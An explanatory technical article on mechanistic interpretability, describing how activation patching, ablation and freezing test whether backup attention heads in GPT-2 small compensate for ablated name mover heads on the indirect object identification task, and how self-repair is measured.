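# Using activation patching to test whether backup attention heads take over after ablation

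## What are backup heads, ablation and activation patching?

A backup head is an attention head in a language model that contributes little to some behaviour when the model runs normally, but supports that behaviour when researchers disable the heads that usually carry it. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one word of a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts, often test a part by ablation: they replace its output with something uninformative and measure how much worse the model performs. If other parts compensate, a part the model relied on looks dispensable. Researchers can check for this with activation patching, which means copying internal values recorded in one run of a model into another run.

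Most of the evidence on backup heads concerns one small model and one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small predicts who receives an object in a sentence with two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses this task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and partly because there is so much earlier work to compare against.

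### The residual stream and the attention heads

GPT-2 small splits a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each name in this prompt is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position in the text separately.

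Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the last position of the example, above the word "to", the total after twelve layers is (leaving out constant bias terms):

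final vector = embedding of "to" + 144 head outputs + 12 MLP outputs

The model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with a separate term for every head and every MLP. A component's term for "Mary" is its direct effect on the logit of "Mary", meaning what it adds by itself, not counting anything that later components do with its output. Just before the unembedding, GPT-2 small applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the whole vector according to its size, so the terms add up to the logit only if the analyst holds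 that scaling fixed at its value from that run.

An attention head does two jobs that one can study apart: it selects positions to draw on, and it copies something from them. From the vector at the current position the head computes a query. From the vector at that position and at each earlier one it computes a key and a value. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the weights determine how the values mix:

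weight on position j = softmax over j of (query · key at j) / √d

head output = (sum over j of weight on j × value at j) × output matrix

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. In the example, a head whose query at "to" matches the key at "Mary" places most of its weight on "Mary". The matrices that compute the value and the output determine whether this raises the logit of "Mary", lowers it or does something unrelated.

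Queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream, which by layer 10 already contains whatever the heads of layer 9 added. Changing an earlier head's output may therefore make a later head attend to a different word or copy different information, even though the later head's weights haven't changed. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence composition. For example, when GPT-2 small processes the Mary-and-John sentence, four heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the queries of the heads that copy the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced what those four heads contributed to the queries, the copying heads attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

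A head can respond only to the ablation of heads in earlier layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head in layer 10 can respond to the loss of a head in layer 9 but not to the loss of another head in layer 10.

### The name-completion task

The indirect object identification (IOI) task uses sentences like the example. An opening clause introduces two names, the next clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should supply the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects and using both orders of the two names.

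They scored the model by the logit difference, which in the example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the correct name outscored the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Other words compete too, so the correct name's average probability was only 49%. That competition probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a much lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, if it counts a prompt as solved only when the correct name outscores every other token.

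The logit difference is harder to grasp than accuracy, but it isolates the choice between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which raises the logits of all names equally cancels out of the difference. The difference also depends almost linearly on the residual stream. A component that adds two units to the logit of "Mary" alone adds two units to the difference regardless of the other components, whereas the same addition might raise the probability of "Mary" by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. They warn that the difference can grow because the logit of "John" fell rather than because that of "Mary" rose, so it is useful to look at the two logits separately.

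Three heads do most of the final copying. Wang and colleagues call them name movers and label them 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by layer and then by head, counting from zero. From the last position, these heads attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name's position through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

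Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, which would reduce the training penalty for confident mistakes. These heads matter when studying compensation because the logit difference can recover after an ablation either if some head raises the logit of "Mary" more or if a negative name mover stops lowering it.

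In what follows the three name movers are the primary heads, the ones that the experimenter ablates.

### Three ways to ablate a head

To ablate head 9.9, the experimenter runs the model as usual up to that head, replaces the head's output with something else, and runs the rest of the model. The choice of replacement affects what the result means.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. It is simple and needs no other data. But zero is an arbitrary value for a head whose output is normally never zero, and later components may depend on that output's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, recommends it only where no suitable pair of contrasting inputs exists, because it pushes the network into states outside its ordinary range.

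Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps whatever is the same across the set and removes whatever varies. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same shape as IOI prompts but three different names, such as "Anna and Peter went to the store; Susan gave a drink to", where no name is the right answer. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. After this ablation, a name mover's output still indicates that a name belongs here, but no longer indicates which one.

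Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from one other prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran the model on an unrelated stretch of text, stored the head's output, and inserted it while the model processed the original text. Because the head produced this vector itself, it is closer to a normal output than zeros would be. However, it also carries specific information from the other text. If the replacement comes from the Anna-and-Peter sentence, for example, the name mover's output may now promote "Anna". A single replacement can be unrepresentative, so experimenters average the results over many replacements.

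### Activation patching in two directions

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching. In Heimersheim and Nanda's general procedure, the experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one of them and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt, replacing a chosen activation with the one saved from the first run. All later components recompute from the altered residual stream, and the experimenter compares the new logits with those of the unpatched run.

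The clean prompt is the Mary-and-John sentence. The corrupted prompt is the same sentence but ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching can copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, or the other way around.

- Noising takes an activation from the corrupted run and inserts it into the clean run. If the logit difference drops, the model needed the information that the patch removed.
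- Denoising takes an activation from the clean run and inserts it into the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" returns, the inserted activation was enough to restore it.

Not all studies use both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), for instance, tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising for later work. The choice matters because the two directions can give different results for the same component, especially when one component can stand in for another.

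The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what a patch can reveal. Changing the giver from "John" to "Mary" still leaves both names in the prompt and one of them repeated, so patching traces how the model represents the recipient. It will miss a head that only detects that some name occurs twice. Finding such a head requires a corrupted prompt with no repeated name, such as one that ends "Alice gave a drink to".

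### A small loss with two explanations

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers together, which changed the logit difference by only 0.28, about 11% of its intact value of 2.57. The change could be this small because the name movers hardly matter, or because they matter a great deal and later components made up for most of the loss.

If ablating a head changes the output by less than the head's direct effect, other components may be compensating. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 must have come from changes elsewhere in the model, and they call this discrepancy self-repair. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are among the heads with the largest direct effects on the logit difference, so unimportance is a weak explanation if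 ablating them has little effect. Subtracting the two effects doesn't show which component made up the difference, so an experimenter who suspects a particular later head has to intervene on that head.

The method compares four runs on the same prompt.

| Run | Primary heads | Later head under test | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Compute normally | Computes normally | Sets the baseline; the experimenter records the later head's output |
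| Ablated | Ablated | Free to respond | Measures the loss; the experimenter records the later head's changed output |
| Ablated, later head frozen | Ablated | Overwritten with its output from the intact run | Tests whether the loss grows when the head cannot respond |
| Intact, reverse patch | Compute normally | Overwritten with its output from the ablated run | Tests what the changed output does while the primary heads still work |

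Wang and colleagues use "freezing" to mean editing something early in a run and then holding a later activation at the value it has on the same prompt without the edit. Freezing requires no second prompt unless the ablation itself uses one. The activations recorded in the two runs differ only because the primary heads were working in one and ablated in the other.

Freezing a backup head at its normal output should lower the ablated model's logit difference further, because that output is less helpful than the one the head produces after ablation. Denoising also copies an activation from an undamaged run into a damaged one, but its usual aim is to restore the behaviour.

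Freezing one head also leaves the other later heads and the MLPs free to respond. If several heads together compensate for the loss of the name movers, the rest may compensate for the frozen head too, in which case the experimenter has to freeze them as a group.

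## What should be recorded after the primary heads are ablated?

Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads while looking for name movers they might have missed. They suspected there were more because most kinds of head in their circuit had several copies. To reveal any others, they ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or roughly 0.18 if it started from the average of 3.56.

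The logit difference is a single number, and it can't show which heads now supported "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore measured every head's direct effect again, this time in the ablated model. They used a method they call path patching:

1. Run the model on the Mary-and-John sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names and save the output of the head under test.
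3. Run the Mary-and-John sentence again, giving the head under test its output from step 2. Hold every other head at its output from step 1, so that none of them can react. The MLPs recompute as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with its value in step 1. The drop is the direct effect of the head under test.

After the ablation, several heads that had made small positive contributions became the main contributors. The two negative name movers no longer lowered the logit difference as much, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it.

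Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. They didn't test this. Rushing and Nanda later measured self-repair in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### The eight heads on the 2022 list

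Wang and colleagues selected eight backup heads by taking those that raised the logit difference after the ablation, excluding any that already had another role in the circuit, and keeping the ones with an effect above 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The last column of the table lists the name movers in earlier layers than the backup head. The backup head can respond only to the ablation of these name movers.

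| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact run | Name movers in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Attends and writes much like a name mover | None |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much like name movers | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copies both | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises "John" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
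| 11.9 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copies both | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying the second "John", which would lower the logit difference, but the appendix describes it as writing "negatively". If "negatively" means that the head lowers the logit of "John", the appendix's description fits better with the paper listing 9.7 among the heads that help.

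Later papers don't always use the same list. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also labels 11.6 a backup name mover and credits the label to Wang and colleagues, whose appendix doesn't list that head. The label may be a mistake, or it may come from another version of the paper, since the circuit has 28 heads in the conference abstract and 26 in the preprint. Head 11.6 did respond when Ahmad and colleagues altered 9.6 and 9.9, and more strongly than four of the six documented backups in layers 10 and 11. An experimenter has good reason to test it, but should not count it among the eight when comparing results with the 2022 paper.

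### Heads that cannot respond

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before the third, 10.0. Ablating those three heads doesn't change the inputs to 9.0 and 9.7, so their outputs are the same in the intact and ablated runs. Ahmad and colleagues left both heads out of their analysis for this reason.

They are on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, not by how much it had changed. A head whose modest contribution stayed the same can rise in such a ranking because the heads above it are gone. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that influence the name movers' queries also had a positive effect after the ablation, and they can't have responded to it either, because they come before every name mover. Wang and colleagues kept them off the list of backups only because they already had a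 role.

Head 9.0 can become more important even though its output stays the same. Its importance is how much removing it reduces the model's performance, which depends on how the rest of the model uses its output. Ablating the name movers changes what later heads and MLPs read from the residual stream, and they may rely more on 9.0 as a result. Even the direct effect that Wang and colleagues measured can change, because path patching lets the MLPs recompute and so includes what they do with the head's output.

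Ahmad and colleagues saw only slight changes of this kind. They altered heads 9.6 and 9.9 by varying amounts and measured how much each circuit head contributed to the model's choice between the names, allowing later components to react. The contributions of six heads in layer 9 or earlier stayed practically the same. Those of the other heads in these layers changed about a tenth as much as those of the heads in layers 10 and 11.

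Freezing head 9.0 or patching it in the reverse direction changes nothing, because its output is the same in both runs. If a researcher freezes 9.0 along with other heads and the logit difference falls, the fall is due to the other heads. To find out whether the ablated model needs 9.0, the researcher has to ablate it along with the name movers.

The layer order also gives a simple check on the code. If the experimenter ablates 9.6 and 9.9 first and then also ablates 10.0, the second step should not change the outputs of 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10. If it does, the code is probably altering something other than the intended heads.

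### What to record in both runs

A ranking of heads made after the ablation includes both heads that changed in response and heads that were already contributing. To separate them, the experimenter runs each prompt twice, once on the intact model and once with the primary heads ablated, and records the same quantities both times.

The experimenter should first record the logit difference, which shows how much performance dropped. The two logits should also be saved separately to show which of them changed. Keeping values for every prompt, not only the average, helps because Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair of the same head varied widely from one token to the next. Later components made up for almost none of the head's contribution on some tokens and more than all of it on others.

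The second quantity is the direct effect of every later head. Path patching is one way to get it, but it needs a separate run for each head. Direct logit attribution is quicker, because it needs only the head's output at the last position:

direct effect = head output · (unembedding column for "Mary" − unembedding column for "John") / LayerNorm scale

The dot product measures how far the head's output points towards "Mary" and away from "John". A single run of the model gives this value for all 144 heads. Path patching also counts whatever the MLPs do with the head's output as part of its direct effect, which direct logit attribution leaves out. For 9.0, direct logit attribution gives the same value in both runs as long as the experimenter uses the same LayerNorm scale. If each run has its own scale, the value can shift slightly even though the head's output is unchanged.

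Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output, which they think explains why earlier studies of self-repair found compensating components only in late layers. The problem is less serious for a test of the name movers, since any head that responds to them is in layer 10 or 11. But even there, the method does not detect a layer 10 head that helps only by influencing a head in layer 11.

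Attention patterns help explain why a direct effect changed. For the name-completion task, the experimenter needs to record the attention from the last position to "Mary" and to each occurrence of "John". Attention is a fair guide to a name mover's output in the intact model, where Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how much a name mover attends to a name and how strongly it raises that name's logit.

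The change in attention to a name is a poor guide when the experimenter doesn't know which kind of head is responding. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) used GPT-2 small's weights to work out how the name movers affect attention in later heads. When a name mover copies a name, backup heads attend less to that name and negative name movers attend more. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit, while the negative name movers attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. Both changes increase the logit difference.

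Attention patterns are especially important to record if the experimenter ablates the name movers only at the last position, where they act in this task. The residual stream at earlier positions then stays the same, as do the keys and values that later heads compute from it. A later head can change its output only by redistributing its attention or through the part of its output that comes from the last position itself, so it can't start copying different information from the position of "Mary". If the experimenter ablates the name movers at every position, the keys and values at earlier positions can change too.

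Finally, the experimenter should save each later head's full output vector. The direct effect measures only how far that vector favours "Mary" over "John", but the vector may also contain information that later heads use in their queries. The experimenter will also need the full vectors for freezing and for the reverse patch. Gong and colleagues intervene one step earlier, on the head's share of the input to the layer's output matrix. This works equally well, because that share fully determines what the head adds to the residual stream.

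### Calculating self-repair

With these recordings the experimenter can calculate how much of the name movers' contribution the rest of the model replaced. Let Δ stand for the value in the ablated run minus the value in the intact run. If the LayerNorm scale stays fixed, the logit difference is the sum of all direct effects plus a constant, so its change is the sum of their changes:

Δ logit difference = Δ direct effect of the ablated heads + sum of Δ direct effects of later components

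Components that come before the ablated heads, or run alongside them, drop out of the sum because their outputs don't change. Moving the ablated heads' term to the other side gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda use:

self-repair = Δ logit − Δ direct effect of the ablated head

In their example, where a head adds 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by 0.2 after ablation, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same formula works for the logit difference and for several heads ablated at once, as long as all the direct effects are measured on the same quantity. Rushing and Nanda use a single logit, so they first shift all logits so that their mean is zero. Otherwise, a change that raised every logit equally would look like repair, even though it left the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference doesn't need this correction.

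The example assumes that ablation reduces the head's direct effect from 0.5 to zero. This is exactly true for zero ablation. It is usually close to true for resample ablation, because output from an unrelated text is unlikely to favour the correct token. Replacing the head's output with its average over three-name sentences may still raise the logits of names in general, but the average should favour neither "Mary" nor "John", so most of its effect cancels out of the logit difference. Calculating the replacement's direct effect is safer than assuming it is zero.

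Self-repair can also be negative. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.7 after ablation, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components depended on the head and performed worse without it. When the ablated head had a negative direct effect, they expect negative self-repair because later components compensate for losing a head that lowered the correct logit.

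### One component's share of the repair

Self-repair is a total, and an experimenter usually wants to know how much of it came from a particular head. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effect of each later head before and after ablating the name movers, and defined a component's share as

share = (direct effect after − direct effect before) / sum of the same change over all later components

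In an invented example, head 10.10 rises from 0.1 to 0.4, head 10.7 rises from −0.8 to −0.3, and a third head falls from 0.2 to zero. The changes are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the heads' shares of the total change are 50%, 83% and −33%. The shares sum to 100%, but a single share can be negative or exceed 100%, and a large one may reflect a small total. It is better to report the changes next to the shares.

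In this example, most of the repair comes from 10.7, which still lowers the logit difference after the ablation, but by less than before. Negative name movers also matter in the real model, where McDougall and colleagues estimate that 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the repair. A researcher who recorded only the eight backup heads would have missed this part.

The result also depends on which components the sum includes. McDougall and colleagues plotted attention heads. If the sum leaves out the MLPs, it gives a head's share of the repair done by attention heads, which may be quite different from its share of total self-repair.

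The choice of ablated heads matters for the same reason. The text of *Copy Suppression* describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions only those in layer 9. If head 10.0 is not ablated, it is one of the later heads and may do some of the repair. When Ahmad and colleagues altered only 9.6 and 9.9, head 10.0 responded.

### The recordings repeated in 2026

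When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

The starting value of 0.57 is more than a fifth of the intact logit difference, so the backup heads as a group were already contributing before the ablation. The rise of 1.11 came almost entirely from the six heads in layers 10 and 11, because heads 9.0 and 9.7 could add to it only through a change in LayerNorm scaling.

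Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which reduces the name movers' direct effect to exactly zero. With the same fixed scaling as before, the figures fit into the earlier equation as follows:

−0.28 = −(name movers' direct effect) + 1.11 + (changes in all other components)

Other components also change after the ablation, including the two negative name movers, so the experimenter has to record the name movers' own direct effect to calculate how much of it the backup heads replaced. If only the backup heads had changed, that direct effect would have been 1.39, and the backup heads would have replaced about 80% of it.

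A rise in direct effect would be weak evidence of backup behavior if most heads reacted this way to any large disturbance. Gong and colleagues therefore ablated progressively more of the name movers and compared the backup heads with a matched set of random heads. The backup heads' response grew as more name movers were ablated, while the random heads' response stayed flat, so a general reaction to damage is unlikely to explain the rise.

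The figures differ from those of 2022 for several reasons. Even before ablation, the logit difference was 3.56 in the earlier study and 2.57 in the later one, probably because the prompts differed. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates with the names in both orders, while Gong and colleagues used 96 versions of a single template, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which the recipient always comes first.

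The loss after ablation was 5% in the 2022 study and 11% in the 2026 study, but the studies used different prompts and different types of ablation. Wang and colleagues inserted an average, which, unlike zero ablation, keeps the information that a name belongs here. Later components may use that information. To find out how much each difference contributed to the larger loss, an experimenter would have to run both ablations on the same prompts.

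The direct effects are even harder to compare because Wang and colleagues measured them by path patching and Gong and colleagues by direct logit attribution. Both studies still found that the loss was small and that the backup heads contributed more after the ablation than before.

### Why a rise in direct effect is not enough

Direct effects divide a run's logit difference among the components that produced it. They don't show what the logit difference would have been if one component had behaved differently, because that change would also have altered the input to later components.

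Suppose head 10.10 adds 0.3 more to the logit difference after the ablation than before. The negative name mover 11.10 comes after it and attends more to a name that earlier heads have already promoted. Suppose 11.10 responds to the extra output of 10.10 by lowering the difference by 0.2. If the experimenter keeps 10.10's output as it was before the ablation, the model loses the 0.3, but 11.10 no longer takes away the 0.2. The logit difference therefore falls by only 0.1, a third of the rise in 10.10's direct effect.

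The recordings can also miss a head that contributes to the repair. A head in layer 10 might keep the same direct effect after the ablation but change the query of 11.9 so that 11.9 attends to "Mary". The whole repair would then appear to come from 11.9, even though 11.9 would not have changed without the earlier head.

If a head's output changes after the ablation and its direct effect rises, that is good evidence that the head responded to the loss of the name movers. To test whether this response preserves the preference for "Mary", the experimenter has to prevent it and measure the logit difference again.

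## How does patching show that the backup heads' response preserves the behaviour?

The experimenter can prevent a later head's response by freezing the head at its intact-run output. For a set S of primary heads and a set U of candidate backup heads, the procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a prompt and save the output of every head in U at the last position.
2. Run the same prompt with S ablated and record the logit difference.
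3. Run it again with S ablated in the same way. Whenever the computation reaches a head in U, replace that head's output with the one from step 1. Let everything else recompute, and record the logit difference again.
4. Subtract the second logit difference from the first, and average over prompts.

Writing m for the logit difference, Gong and colleagues define the result as

repair(U given S) = m(S ablated) − m(S ablated, U frozen)

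A positive value means the model did better when the heads in U could respond, and a negative value means it did worse.

Two checks catch most coding errors. Freezing U without ablating S should leave the logits unchanged, because each frozen head keeps the output it would have produced anyway. Freezing heads 9.0 and 9.7 after ablating the name movers should also change nothing. With resample ablation, steps 2 and 3 need the same replacement vectors, or the subtraction also includes the difference between the two sets of vectors.

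### A model with two parts

Suppose a primary component outputs a = 1, a backup outputs b = max(0, 1 − a), and the model's score is a + b. If a falls below 1, the backup makes up the difference.

| Run | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a ablated, b frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intact, reverse patch of b | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ablating head a alone leaves the score at 1, so a looks useless. Ablating head b alone also leaves the score at 1, because b's output was already zero, so b looks useless too. Freezing b's output at zero while a is ablated lowers the score to 0. The repair is the score with only a ablated minus the score with b also frozen, or 1 − 0 = 1.

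In this model, freezing b in the third run gives the same result as ablating it, because b's normal output is zero. Real backup heads usually contribute something before the ablation. Suppose that b normally outputs 0.2 and rises to 1 when a is missing, so that b = 0.2 + 0.8 × max(0, 1 − a). The intact score is 1.2, and ablating a lowers it to 1. Freezing b then lowers the score by another 0.8, whereas ablating b lowers it by 1. The extra 0.2 is b's normal contribution and isn't part of the repair.

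### Freezing and ablating the backups in GPT-2 small

The same distinction matters in the name-completion circuit. The next table gives average logit differences from Gong and colleagues, calculated where necessary from the losses they report.

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Intact | 2.57 |
| Eight documented backups ablated | 2.27 |
| Three name movers ablated | 2.29 |
| Name movers ablated, backups frozen | 1.72 |
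| Name movers and backups ablated | 1.27 |

After the name movers are ablated, freezing the backups lowers performance by a further 0.57, while ablating them lowers it by a further 1.02. The 1.02 overstates the repair because it includes what the backups already contributed in the intact model. Without the backups' response, ablating the name movers would have lowered performance by 0.85 instead of 0.28, about three times as much.

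One could also correct the ablation result by subtracting the drop that ablating the backups causes in the intact model. In the toy model this gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same drop that freezing causes. In GPT-2 small, where the drop to subtract is 0.30, it gives 0.72, somewhat more than the 0.57 from freezing. Gong and colleagues don't explain this gap, but the model may rely more on heads 9.0 and 9.7 once the name movers are gone, a change that freezing can't detect.

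Gong and colleagues built a toy model for another purpose that shows how far the two tests can diverge. In a simplified version, b always outputs 1, and a later step uses it only to the extent that a is missing:

score = a + (1 − a) × b

With a = 1, the score is 1 whatever b does. The score stays at 1 after ablating a, and drops to 0 after ablating b as well. Freezing b has no effect because b's output never changed. The later step that reads b responds to the ablation. Freezing therefore tests whether a change in a head's output matters, and it can miss a component that the model relies on more even though its output stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues saw only slight changes in reliance of this kind in the name-completion circuit.

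### What freezing different sets of heads costs

Gong and colleagues froze several sets of eight heads after ablating the name movers. The ± values are standard deviations over four samples of prompts.

| Frozen heads | Loss in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
| Heads whose ablation effect grows most after the name movers are gone | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
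| Heads whose ablation effect is largest after the name movers are gone | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Heads whose output size varies most closely with that of the name movers | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |
| Heads with the highest gradient-based importance in the intact model | 1.36 ± 0.03 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 on average |

The 0.57 comes entirely from the six documented backups in layers 10 and 11, since the other two can't respond. The paper's own method, in the second row, reduces the model's performance more even though only half of its heads are on the 2022 list, so heads outside that list must also contribute to the repair.

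The random sets are a weak comparison. Their average loss is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the documented backups' loss of 0.57 is within one standard deviation of that average. The random sets contain an average of 0.25 documented backups each, which would fit four sets, one for each sample of prompts, with one documented backup among them. If so, the spread depends heavily on which heads were drawn. For example, losses of about 0.1 for three of the sets and 0.8 for the fourth would produce roughly these figures.

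Choosing the random heads from all layers would create a further problem. Of the 141 heads other than the name movers, 118 are in layer 9 or earlier and can't respond to the ablation, which leaves 23 that can. A random set of eight would contain 1.3 of these on average, and nearly a quarter of such sets would contain none, so their loss would be zero by construction. Drawing many sets from the 23 heads in layers 10 and 11 would make a fairer comparison.

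In another experiment, Gong and colleagues matched the control heads to the backups by layer. They chose a second set of five likely backups without using any measurement made after ablating the name movers. It includes three documented backups and heads 11.1 and 11.6. Ahmad and colleagues had also labelled 11.6 a backup. Freezing gave a repair of 0.51 for this set and 0.13 for control heads in the same layers with similar ablation effects in the intact model. This comparison is better evidence than the one with random sets that freezing just any late heads wouldn't cause the same loss.

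The heads in the third row were selected because they matter a great deal to the ablated model, but freezing them barely weakens the behaviour. Probably many of them come before the name movers or run in parallel with them. Either way, the behaviour doesn't depend on their outputs changing.

Freezing the set with no documented backups causes a loss of 1.36, possibly because the set contains negative name movers. Freezing head 10.7, a negative name mover, would keep it suppressing "Mary" at full strength even though the name movers no longer promote that name. Gong and colleagues report that 10.7 repeatedly appeared in another set, which they chose by the change in direct effect, and that freezing this set caused a loss of 1.62. They don't say whether 10.7 also explains the losses of 1.36 and 1.97. They warn that a larger loss doesn't make a set a better match for the missing backup heads.

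### Why the loss is half the gain in direct effect

The combined direct effect of the documented backup heads rose by 1.11 after the ablation, but freezing them caused a drop of only 0.57. Gong and colleagues don't test why the two figures differ, so the explanations here are hypotheses.

Later components may have been cancelling part of the backups' extra contribution. For example, the negative name mover 11.10 may suppress "Mary" more when the layer 10 backups promote it more. MLPs could have a similar effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that late MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter language model often lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and lower it less when an attention layer that supported that prediction is ablated. It is an open question whether the MLPs of GPT-2 small react this way to the backup heads.

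LayerNorm may account for some of the gap, because the direct effects behind the 1.11 use each run's own scaling. In a Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one late head reduced the scaling factor on every token they examined. Dividing by a smaller number makes every direct effect larger, even for a head whose output hasn't changed. But LayerNorm is unlikely to be the main reason, since the backups' unchanged outputs had a direct effect of 0.57 and the scaling factor would have to fall by about half to add the missing 0.54. Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm fixed when they ranked candidate heads, but they did not report freezing losses under that condition.

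An experimenter could test these hypotheses by freezing the backups and holding every other later component, along with the LayerNorm scale, at its value from the ablated run. The loss should then equal the rise in direct effect, as long as the same scale applies to both measurements. The experimenter could then let the layer 11 heads, the MLPs and LayerNorm respond again, one group at a time, to see which reduces the loss. This experiment appears to be unpublished.

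### Freezing heads one at a time and together

A single frozen head may cost nothing because another head takes over from it. Adding a second backup to the toy model shows how. Suppose the first backup supplies what the primary lacks and the second supplies whatever is still missing:

b₁ = max(0, 1 − a)

b₂ = max(0, 1 − a − b₁)

When the experimenter ablates a, b₁ rises to 1 and b₂ stays at 0. If the experimenter also freezes b₁ at 0, b₂ rises to 1 and the score doesn't change. Freezing b₂ alone doesn't change the score either, so each head has a repair of 0 on its own. Freezing both lowers the score to 0, so their joint repair is 1. Recording the outputs before and after the ablation would also have missed b₂, because it responds only when b₁ can't.

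In GPT-2 small, any head in layer 11, including 11.2 and 11.9, could compensate for a frozen backup in layer 10 in this way. The four documented backups in layer 10 can't compensate for one another because they run in parallel.

Ablation results suggest that the backups overlap somewhat. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues ablated the eight documented backups one at a time. The drop averaged 0.102 per head, or 0.82 in total. Ablating all eight together caused a drop of 1.02. The individual drops therefore understate what the heads contribute as a group, though this experiment removed the heads' entire output, not just their response.

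Gong and colleagues also froze heads one at a time to check whether their selection score predicts how much each head contributes to the repair. With the name movers ablated, the rank correlation averaged only 0.20 over three sentence templates. The order of the layers explains some of this weakness. If the comparison included all 141 heads, the 118 that can't respond tied at zero repair, which limits any score without ties to a correlation of about 0.64. The paper doesn't report the repair of individual heads, so it remains unclear how the 0.57 divides among the six backups that can respond.

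The experimenter should therefore freeze the candidates one at a time and in combination. Six heads give only 64 combinations, few enough to run them all. It also helps to freeze every later component except one head and measure how much of the logit difference that head can preserve by itself. In the toy model, b₂ would preserve all of it, even though freezing b₂ alone does not reduce the logit difference.

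### Freezing everything downstream

If the experimenter ablates the name movers and freezes all later heads, all later MLPs and the LayerNorm scale, nothing can compensate, so the logit difference falls by exactly the name movers' direct effect. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the output after changing one component and resetting all the others to their values from the intact run.

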